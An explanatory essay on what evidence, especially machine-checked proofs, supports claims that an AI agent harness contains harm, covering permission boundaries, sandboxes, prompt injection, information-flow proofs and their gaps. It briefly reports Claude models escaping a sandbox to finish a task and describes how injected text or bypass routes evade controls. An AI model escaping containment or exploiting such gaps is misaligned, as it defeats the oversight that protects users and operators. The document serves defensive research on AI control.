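# What Evidence Supports a Claim That an Agent Harness Prevents Harm

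## What an agent harness does and what a safety claim about it must say

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read a file, search the web or run a command. The model itself produces only text. An agent harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns some of that text into action. It runs the tool calls, applies permissions and passes the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are popular harnesses for programming, and similar products now do office work.

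The term "agent harness" is recent, and people define it differently. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses "agent" and "harness" for the same piece of software. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists eleven aspects of building one, from memory to budget control. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components and exclude the model's weights and the files or systems the agent works on. To show how much the harness matters, they give the example of a set of 50 mobile-programming tasks on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

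Harnesses are attractive for safety because they are conventional software and the model can act on the world only through them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares the harness to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set threshold whatever went wrong in the plant. If the harness blocks every dangerous action, what the model was going to do may not matter much. The claim that a harness prevents harm depends on many assumptions, although this reasoning makes it tempting.

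### From the model's output to an effect

A hypothetical office agent at a mail-order company is allowed to read one folder of customer complaints, call three tools (a file reader, a spreadsheet calculator and a web client), and send traffic to a few approved domains, including the parcel carrier's. The company claims that customer data does not leave the company. Claude Cowork, a desktop product described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, has roughly the same setup. The user selects a workspace folder, and the agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can access almost nothing else on the user's computer. A filter allows outgoing traffic only to listed domains.

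Suppose an employee asks the agent why complaints about late parcels rose in May. The harness combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools and the employee's question into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, it names the file reader and gives the path of the May complaints file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own," so no file has been opened yet.

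Before it runs the tool, the harness compares the request with the policy, the written rule for which actions the harness must allow and which it must refuse. The boundary is the point in the harness where this comparison happens. The office agent's policy has three lines: the path must be inside the folder, the tool must be on the list, and any web address must belong to an approved domain.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a boundary of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a policy permits it. One of the sample rules allows a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The gateway can therefore restrict the quantity to permitted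 values but cannot verify that it matches what the customer ordered.

If the request passes, the harness runs the file reader, perhaps inside a sandbox. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a process can reach, whatever the process does. The sandbox and the permission check are separate safeguards, and Gertler and colleagues point out that one can fail without the other. A process in an intact sandbox can still destroy files it had no permission to touch if those files are within its reach, and a cautious approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a vendor reports only a single "security layer", customers cannot tell which of these failures to worry about.

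The harness adds the tool's output, here the text of the complaints, to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may now request the carrier's delivery notices for May. The boundary checks the domain, and the web client sends a request to a computer outside the company. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the employee that contains no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so the boundary may have to make hundreds of decisions for one employee's question.

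### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers by origin. User misuse covers people who direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Outside attackers work through the files, tools and network connections that the agent uses. They may attack the harness as they would any other program, or they may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, or slipping them in through its user, to make the agent serve someone else's purpose. The mail-order company is exposed to prompt injection because anyone can write a complaint.

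The origin of a danger matters because many defences work against one source and not another. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions does little to stop an employee who wants to leak the customer list. Limits on what the agent can reach depend less on the source. In Anthropic's example, if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can steal them from it. AWS accordingly advises its customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to put the controls outside it.

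Some harnesses instead ask the user to approve each risky action. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and also concluded that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

### The reference monitor

The idea of placing one check between an untrusted program and everything it might access is more than fifty years old. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that user or program may do.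 The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. That check was off for most of the operating system's work, including work on a user's behalf, so the mechanism did not always run. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse.

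Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it calls for skepticism about any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that access should depend on having permission rather than on the absence of a prohibition. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for years. The office agent's folder, tools and domains are all lists of permissions.

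A harness boundary is a reference monitor whose access matrix has the agent as a row and files, tools and domains as columns. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which the boundary only partly provides. It can establish that a request came from the agent, but not whose purpose the request serves, because, as AWS notes, language models do not robustly separate commands from data. A sentence in a complaint letter may steer the next tool call just as the employee's question did, so the policy has to be safe no matter who is steering.

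### What a testable claim contains

If the company announces that its harness is safe, no test could confirm it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder had already given the reason. The absence of all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", the hired attackers of the day. If such a team fails to break in, the most anyone can conclude is that the system's security is unknown.

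Because "safe" is vague, the claim is also hard to refute. If a customer list turns up on the internet, the company can reply that it meant safe against outsiders, or that it meant last month's version. A testable claim rules out these replies by specifying the harm, the threat, the configuration, the exposure and the tolerated frequency.

The claim must define what "leave the company" means. Unless the company hosts the model itself, the harness sends every prompt, including the complaints, to the model provider's servers. The claim must either count that as a leak or name the provider as a permitted recipient. If it names the provider, the harm is customer data reaching anyone else outside the company. Assessors have to look for this harm throughout the run, because grading only the final answer can count a run that leaked data as a success. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who audited ten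 harness configurations using 210 tasks, stress that a harness can return a correct and harmless answer after the agent has opened forbidden files or leaked private information.

A safety claim should define the threat, which is also the first step in Anderson's recipe for building a secure system. The mail-order company might include careless and hostile employees, a misbehaving model, and outsiders who can plant text where the agent will read it. It might exclude an employee who photographs the screen. Such exclusions are legitimate as long as everyone can see them.

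The configuration is the exact model, harness version, policy, set of tools and sandbox settings. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record with five parts: what ships, what may change, the settings when a run begins, the changes during the run, and the state at its end. The record includes changes during the run because some agents can edit their own tools and settings. The configuration can also greatly change a safety result. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary report from OpenAI that, in one internal evaluation, its models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside the scope of the test could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than under the research set-up. This is a developer's figure for a single evaluation, not a general multiplier, but it is a good reason not to apply a result from one configuration to another without further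 argument.

Exposure is the amount and kind of use the claim covers. A count of tasks may be too coarse a measure. Liu and colleagues found that violations accumulate as runs get longer, so 100,000 quick lookups and 100,000 day-long projects are different exposures.

Finally, the claim must state how often the harm may occur. A mathematical proof can support "never" for a model of the system, but counting trials can only support a rate. To use invented figures, the company might claim that in the stated configuration and against the stated threats, on average no more than one of the 100,000 office tasks run each year sends customer data to anyone but the model provider. A single leak would not refute this claim. Five in one year would be hard to reconcile with it, because if tasks are independent, five or more leaks would occur in only about 0.4% of years at the tolerated rate.

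### The five sub-claims

Even in this form, the claim depends on several different facts. One way to find them is to suppose that a customer's address has leaked and ask how. The data may have left by a route that avoids the boundary. If it went through the boundary, either the policy allowed it, or the policy forbade it and the boundary passed it anyway because of an error in its own code or in something it runs on. If none of this is possible in the system that the assessors examined, the system in use must differ from it. Moon and Varshney divide the failures of a formally proved harness in a similar way. They trace them to a proof that fails, an effect that bypasses the modelled interface, or a policy that doesn't match what its writers intended, and they separately list the components that must be trusted for the proof to hold.

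Policy adequacy is the sub-claim that actions the policy allows do not cause the harm. The office agent's policy covers folders, tools and domains, but the harm concerns customer data, so an allowed action could still cause it. A request to the carrier's approved site could include a customer's address, and an approved domain may offer functions that the policy's writers never considered. People also misread their own rules. AWS gives an example of an edit that appears to make a policy stricter because it adds a condition to an exception, but the edited policy allows an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product that the old version blocked.

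Complete mediation, applied to a harness, is the sub-claim that every effect the agent can have passes through the boundary. Real products often confine some tools and not others. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, according to guidance from the University of Vermont, permission rules cover every tool, but the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, not the built-in file reader. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox is insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. Anthropic also states that a call to a tool running on the model provider's servers has usually finished by the time it appears in the customer's application, so a boundary inside that application comes too late to stop it.

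Correct enforcement means that the boundary decides each case as the policy requires. The boundary can misapply even a rule as plain as "inside this folder", because a folder can contain a link to a file somewhere else. Anthropic warns that the harness must work out where the link leads before it checks the path. Otherwise, it treats a file outside the folder as one inside it.

The sub-claim "sound foundations" is that the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware beneath the boundary behave as assumed. Anderson worried that somebody might hide "trap doors" in the software under the reference monitor, but an accidental flaw can also make the sub-claim false. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain privileges they should not have had and went undisclosed for nearly a decade.

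The last sub-claim, deployment match, is that the running system and the way people use it match what the assessors examined. A product can change from its first design for good reasons, as Claude Cowork did. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. When start-up failures made the product unusable, the company moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That may well be right, but an assessment of the original design could not establish it. Third parties can also make changes, as when the operator of a remote tool alters it after the customer has approved it.

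All five sub-claims must hold, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A flawless boundary does not stop traffic that goes around it, and a system with complete mediation and correct enforcement will still enforce a bad policy. If any sub-claim is false, the argument no longer rules out a leak, though one may not happen.

### The evidence on offer

People who claim that a harness prevents harm usually offer four kinds of evidence, and some assemble them into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One kind is a soundness proof, a machine-checked proof that a modelled system never breaks a stated policy. Researchers describe the boundary and the policy in a formal language, and a program checks that the proof holds for every input the description allows. Another kind is fuzzing, which means running software on many generated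 inputs and automatically checking each run for failure. For the office agent, a tester might generate millions of file paths and web addresses and compare the boundary's decisions with the policy.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail and adapt their attacks as they learn. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attackers that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Deployment records include logs, incident reports and counts of tasks that ended without known harm. They cover ordinary use and any attacks that happened to occur during it.

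## What a machine-checked proof about a harness establishes

Researchers check soundness proofs about harnesses with tools such as Dafny and Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets the conditions its author specified. Lean is a proof assistant that checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. Such a proof covers every input that the formal description of the harness allows, including cases that no test has tried. But it applies only to that description, so somebody must argue separately that the harness the company runs matches it.

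### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Nobody can write a formula that predicts what a language model will do next, so a proof about an agent has to work without one. Moon and Varshney do this with a method they call containment verification, which proves nothing about the model. In their Dafny code, the model is a procedure with no body that returns an action. Since the code doesn't specify how the procedure chooses that action, the verifier has to check the rest of the program against every action it could return. The check therefore covers an honest model, a confused one, and one that follows an attacker's instructions.

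The actions are typed, so each takes one of a few fixed forms, and the agent can issue no others. Moon and Varshney write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." The office agent might have three forms: read the file at this path, run this calculation, and fetch this web address. "Every action" then means every path, calculation and address, in any order and for any number of steps. It does not include deleting a file, because no form exists for that.

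The proof models the harness as a transition system. Its state holds the information the harness needs to keep, such as the location of the complaints folder and the number of steps so far. When an action arrives, the harness emits a boundary event and moves to a new state. The event is the effect the harness actually lets through, such as reading a file. If the harness blocks the action, it emits a special event with no effect. The model can output any request, so safety has to depend on the events and not on the requests.

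The policy becomes a predicate π(s, a, e, s′) that is either true or false of a single step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action, e is the event and s′ is the state afterwards. For the office agent, it could require that if e reads a file, the path is inside the folder recorded in s, and if e fetches an address, the domain is on the list recorded in s. A refused action satisfies both conditions because it neither reads a file nor fetches an address. A harness that refuses everything would therefore pass, so a proof of this kind does not establish that the agent is useful.

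### Why the soundness theorem holds

Moon and Varshney prove indirectly that the working code obeys the policy. They first write an abstract specification, a simplified harness with only the features that matter for safety, and show that it always obeys the policy. They then show that the implementation never does anything the specification could not do, a relation called refinement.

Let capital letters stand for the specification (states S, events E, policy Π) and small letters for the implementation (s, e, π). The actions a are the same for both. The sign ≈ means "corresponds to", in a sense that the people doing the proof must define. The implementation refines the specification if three conditions hold:

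- The initial states correspond: s₀ ≈ S₀.
- Suppose that s ≈ S, and that the implementation can respond to action a by emitting e and moving to s′. Then the specification can respond to the same a by emitting some E and moving to some S′, with e ≈ E and s′ ≈ S′.
- For any such pair of matching steps, Π(S, a, E, S′) implies π(s, a, e, s′).

Suppose that Π(Sᵢ, aᵢ, Eᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i of every run of the specification, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and that the implementation refines the specification. Then, by the soundness theorem, π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i of every run of the implementation, whatever chooses the actions. That is, if the simplified harness is safe against every possible model, and the real harness does only what the simplified one allows, then the real harness is safe against every possible model too.

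The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the implementation, with any model. The implementation's initial state corresponds to the specification's initial state. When the model's first action moves the implementation one step, the specification can take a matching step on the same action, and the two resulting states correspond. Repeating this for each later action builds a run of the specification with the same sequence of actions. The specification obeys its policy on every sequence, including this one, so by the last refinement condition the implementation also obeys the policy at each step. The proof assumes nothing about how the model chooses its actions, so the result holds for any model.

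The proof must still show that the specification obeys its policy on all of the infinitely many possible sequences. Dafny does this by induction. It checks that the initial state is safe and that any step from a safe state leads to another safe state, so the proof covers runs of any length.

The results so far concern events in a mathematical model. To apply them to deployed software, Moon and Varshney add a corollary: if each externally visible effect of the software is represented by an event in the model, then each such effect obeys the policy. They assume this condition, which they call effect exclusivity. It is essentially the sub-claim of complete mediation. Their guarantee, which they call "universal" in contrast to tests on a finite set of inputs, covers every action that the interface can express but not effects that bypass the interface.

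### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which an agent is a graph of steps and each action determines which step comes next. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. The interface had four types of action. They proved three invariants, statements that stay true throughout a run: every recorded file read is inside the workspace folder, every recorded tool call uses a tool on an approved list, and the number of steps stays within a limit.

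Two of these match lines in the office agent's policy. The line about approved domains has no counterpart because the tool invariant covers which tool runs, not what the agent passes to it. If the mail-order company used this proof unchanged, an approved web client could still send a customer's address anywhere. The company would have to add domains to the policy and prove the new version.

A pipeline of Claude models did most of the proof work, reading the source code, writing the specification and the proof, and repairing the proof when Dafny rejected it. Moon and Varshney ran it four times on two test flows, one an agent that reads files and the other an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a flow, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, which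 reduces the risk of using a model to write proofs, but it can't detect when a correct proof proves the wrong statement.

The verified Dafny code then compiles to Python, which Moon and Varshney tested with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions. It let out only permitted events. They state that the theorem covers their state machine, not the running Python, and that the state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. For the conclusion to hold in practice, everything in their trusted base must also work, and the proof does not cover it. The trusted base includes the policy itself, the definitions of correspondence, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into typed actions.

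Dafny can detect only one of the three sources of deployed failure, an error in the refinement proof, which it rejects before anyone ships the software. It can't detect an effect that bypasses the modelled interface or a policy that omits something its writers cared about. Such failures can easily happen, as with the folder that contains a link to a file elsewhere. If the formal model treats a path as plain text, the path can be "inside the folder" in the model while the operating system opens a file outside it. The harness would then read the wrong file even though the proof is correct.

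### A predicate that is true because it is empty

A proof can also succeed because the statement is vacuously true. For example, "Every recorded file read is inside the folder" is true of a harness that never records its reads, even if it reads files outside the folder.

To guard against empty specifications, Moon and Varshney hid the source code from the model that wrote the safety property, so that it could not simply describe what the code already did. They also required each specification to pass three checks. It had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds, and verification had to fail both when the pipeline stripped the proof of its substance and when a model inserted a plausible error into the proof.

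To test the effect of hiding the code from the model, they ran the pipeline again with the code visible. The results changed little for the file-reading agent. The document-retrieval agent was harder because the template for safety properties had no fields for what this agent did. When the code was hidden, the model used a template field in place of a similar one in the agent, but when the code was visible, it left that field blank because the two didn't match. The predicate about the field was then vacuously true, since the field was empty in every state the system could reach. The specification still passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted the proof.

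The gates missed the problem because they tested the part of the proof that keeps the specification and the implementation consistent. None of them checked whether each safety predicate ever had anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney propose a further check for that. Four runs cannot show how common such failures are, but one failure shows that a proof can check, and its specification can pass its quality tests, without the theorem protecting anything. Someone who receives a proof about a harness should ask for an example of an action that each predicate forbids and confirm that the harness refuses it.

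### Narrow actions and general shells

The theorem's value depends on the list of actions. Suppose the office agent can only read files in one folder and fetch pages from listed domains. The effect of each action is then clear from the action itself, and the policy can allow or block it based on its arguments. If the agent is also given a shell, a tool that runs any command, the argument becomes a program, and one short command can start a script that reads files, changes them and contacts other computers. The event in the model would be "the shell ran this command", which reveals almost nothing about what happened. A policy that permits this event permits whatever the command does. Moon and Varshney accept that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the system is only as safe as the shell.

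A company could allow only a short list of exact commands, but that would again narrow the interface and make the agent less useful. Programming agents do much of their work through a shell, so for the most popular harnesses the theorem would establish little, and safety would depend on the sandbox. Even without a shell, a wider interface means more cases to prove. Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens of action types to future work.

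*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks a shell command by running it, rather than by predicting its effects from its text. The system runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A monitor written in Lean compares these actions with the policy. If the monitor allows them all, the system makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

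The monitor also tracks where data came from. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to GitHub but not to send out a sensitive inventory file. The first upload of the report succeeds. The agent then copies the inventory into the report and issues the same upload command, which the monitor blocks because the report now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label. A policy that checked each command in isolation would have to treat the two uploads alike.

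The policy in Sistla and colleagues' experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, more than most people could check by eye, so they proved in Lean that it has seven properties. Each proof shows that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can take the system from a starting state to one with a given defect. For example, data labelled secret never leaves the local machine, and the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. People can judge seven statements of purpose more easily than 24 interacting rules. The proofs also help catch mistaken edits, like the one in AWS's example, which looked stricter but allowed a forbidden order, because the proof of a property fails if an edit breaks it.

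The theorem, however, covers only the abstract actions, and nobody has proved that the translation from system calls into those actions is right. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by fuzzing and by setting an AI attacker against the system. These tests exposed missing cases, such as hard links, which give one file several names. The theorem offers no protection against these gaps, because the monitor never receives the action that it should refuse. Over three versions, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% in tests with ten tasks. The system also does not yet model databases or background processes, so a policy has to block them outright.

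Some harmful behaviour involves no forbidden data flow, such as a malicious change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues judged that 28.2% of the agent runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another would require a person or model to understand the content, and that no formal monitor could cover these runs.

### Proving that a secret makes no difference

Tether follows one run at a time. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor of this type cannot precisely guarantee noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can see. This property depends on a comparison between runs. For example, if the company replaced one customer's address with another, the traffic to the parcel carrier should look the same. Following the data is not always enough to establish this, because a program can also leak information by not acting. If an agent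 sends a routine message only when an account balance is low, an outsider who sees no message can infer that the balance is high.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a leak of this general kind in CaMeL, an earlier and influential defence against prompt injection. CaMeL tracked data carefully but had no soundness theorem, and its tracking missed what a program revealed by not taking a branch. The paper proposes LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label that marks it as secret, untrusted, both or neither, and every operation passes the labels on. The interpreter that runs the programs and calls the model is written in Lean.

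The main theorem accounts for chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Take two starting points that differ only in what an observer is not allowed to see. For each starting point, let μ₀ and μ₁ respectively give the probability of each outcome the observer can distinguish. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish, for instance when a security check blocks them. The theorem guarantees a single distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, such that μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every outcome.

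If all runs finish, μ₀ and μ₁ each sum to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing. If some runs do not finish, the statistical distance between μ₀ and μ₁ is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if those probabilities were 2% and 4%, the distance would be at most 3%.

Garby and colleagues construct ω by defining a second way of running the program, which skips a computation as soon as it depends on data the observer is not allowed to see. The remaining computation cannot depend on that data, so it gives the same distribution for both starting points. Skipping work can only make a program finish more often, so this distribution is at least as large as μ₀ and μ₁ for every outcome. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running.

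A further theorem shows that if the model's replies follow the assumed probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the mathematical description gives. The theorems therefore apply to the program that runs, whereas Moon and Varshney have to trust a translation into Python. The guarantee still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime working correctly, and on the network code that contacts the model, which the proofs treat as a black box.

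The theorems don't cover information that leaks through whether a run finishes, and they assume that all data sources are inside the program, but real tools and websites are outside it. They also depend on correct labels. If the company forgets to mark its customer list as secret, the interpreter will treat it as public.

Useful agents need one more exception. An employee may ask the agent to pay the bill in a file that comes from outside and is labelled "untrusted". LLMbda lets a program endorse such data by relabelling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot be used to leak secrets, but an endorsed instruction can still cause a harmful payment. In their tests on simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, neither of which contradicted a theorem. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced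 the file's contents.

Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. The number fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The 1,296 runs overstate the enforcement's effect. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so it would probably have failed without any label checking.

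### Memory and the person at the gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the decision to trust outside data in agents that keep a memory between sessions, where an instruction planted today might take effect next month. Its harness gives the main model only an opaque reference to untrusted content. The content stays hidden from that model until a person, or another model acting as a verifier, sees the exact value at a confirmation gate and accepts it.

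The machine-checked proof establishes two theorems. Under Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed, character for character, for that particular tool. Reasoning Integrity concerns two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and random choices but possibly different untrusted content. DT(ρ) is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the person decided, and B(ρ) is the agent's behaviour. The theorem is that if DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂). Untrusted content can therefore influence the agent only by changing what appears at the gate.

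This helps anyone investigating an incident, because there is one record to inspect, but it does not ensure good decisions at the gate. When Jiang and colleagues set the gate to accept everything, attacks on four models succeeded at rates of 0% to 10%, even though both theorems still held. When a language model did the checking, the rate was zero. The open-gate result is concerning because Claude Code users readily approved permission requests.

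A confirmation also authorises more than a user might expect, because it applies to the value and the tool regardless of the purpose, the time or the other arguments. An employee who confirms a customer's email address for a message about a late parcel has also approved that address for later messages sent with the same tool, whatever they contain.

Lean has checked only the single-user core of the system. The scheme for sharing memory between users and its probability bounds have ordinary written proofs. Jiang and colleagues list ten differences between the model in their paper and the one in Lean. They also state that the Lean proofs don't establish that a deployed harness matches the model or that the person confirming is reliable. The harness described in *Agenra* (2026), whose authorisation code runs in Lean, has a similar limit. Its monitor checks that an approval exists and has not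 already been used, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

### How far proof can reach

In all of these systems, the harness can follow its rules perfectly while the rules fail to prevent the harm. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) reports a small test on a simulated file system, in which a harness that used Lean to check conditions before each action blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter injected. A conventional list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The Lean harness missed the other 33% because its conditions were incomplete, although its log showed which conditions needed extending. Koomullil distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is right about the world, and attempts only the first.

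People have long disputed whether proof could ever do the latter. Moon and Varshney connect their work to guaranteed safe AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems formal guarantees of safety. They cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) for the view that writing specifications and proofs is a bottleneck for that programme. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for medicines. The talk gives a more modest example of what proof can do, in which researchers extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained network and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers.

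Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology, unlike a program, have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could work. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, nobody could obtain models and measurements accurate enough for strong guarantees about what an AI system will cause. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, argues similarly that proving a given molecule harmless would require knowledge of biology far beyond current science. The speaker welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

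In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provable safety, argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems that can be verified. He added that the fundamental laws governing everyday matter are already known, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Another participant answered that knowing the laws is not enough, because engineers rarely derive the behaviour of water or steel from them and instead rely on measurements and local approximations.

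The objection most relevant to a harness came from a reader who was otherwise enthusiastic about verified software. One can prove that a program never does certain things to itself or to the devices it controls, but a series of ordinary requests could still trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach and every way those systems might fail. When pressed about proving that an AI's behaviour is safe in general, Omohundro described the narrower aim of making infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware secure against AI attacks.

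That narrower aim is much closer to what harness proofs do. Part of his forecast has also come true, since AI models now write much of the proof in both Moon and Varshney's pipeline and Tether. Modelling the world is still difficult, though. A harness is well suited to proof because paths, tool names and step counts are already symbols, but the harm usually isn't. A proof could establish that the office agent sends requests only to the parcel carrier, but not that the carrier won't display a customer's address on a public tracking page. The further a harm lies beyond the boundary, the more an argument has to rely on other evidence.

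### The sub-claims that a proof supports

Of the sub-claims, a proof most strongly supports correct enforcement. It can cover every case for the modelled boundary, which no amount of testing can do. How much of this applies to the product depends on how close the proved object is to what runs. LLMbda's interpreter is closer to what runs than a state machine whose code must be compiled to Python.

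A proof can also help people judge whether a policy is adequate, by showing that a long list of rules implies a few properties they care about. Someone must still decide whether those properties exclude the harm and check that none of them is vacuous.

The proofs mostly assume complete mediation, though LLMbda's theorems establish part of it. Inside the language, labels follow the data, and a program can mark untrusted data as trusted only by an explicit endorsement. External tools lie outside the language. Moon and Varshney assume that no effect bypasses the interface, and Tether assumes that its tracing misses nothing. The guarantees are therefore not fully independent of the model's abilities. A more capable model cannot make a correct theorem false, but it may be better at finding a route that the theorem does not cover.

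Proofs about a harness normally assume sound foundations, because they treat the operating system and hardware as part of the trusted base. They give limited help with deployment match. Rechecking a proof after an update can take seconds and will catch a change to the modelled code that breaks the policy, but it will miss a new tool that somebody connects outside the model or an employee who starts approving everything.

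## Checking what a proof takes for granted

To audit a proof's trusted base, a reviewer lists everything the proof assumes and then looks for evidence on each item. That evidence has to come from outside the proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, group the assumptions behind any safety proof under four conditions:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
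- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
- The definitions capture what people mean by safety.
- The model in the proof matches the deployed system.

Suppose a vendor offers the mail-order company a proof that its office agent sends requests only to approved domains. The proof checker could contain a bug. The definition of a safe request could cover the domain but not the data sent to it. The proof's model of the web client could represent each fetch as a request to one address, while the real client follows a redirect to another. Any of these flaws could let the harness leak data even though the checker accepted the proof.

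The condition on the theory is the least worrying. Kang and Kim show that a safety proof requires only that the theory be consistent. Suppose the theory proved that no run of the harness breaks the policy, but some run did. The violation would appear after finitely many steps, and the theory is strong enough to confirm any finite computation. It would therefore also prove that a run breaks the policy, contradicting itself. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the condition remains an assumption, but mathematicians rely on the same assumption for their own theorems. Kang and Kim are more concerned about whether the model matches the system, because an attacker can test that on the deployed system.

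### Bugs in three verified systems

The best evidence on where these assumptions fail comes from software already proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet's proofs are in Dafny, and the other two use Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The team also looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies consistent, and found none.

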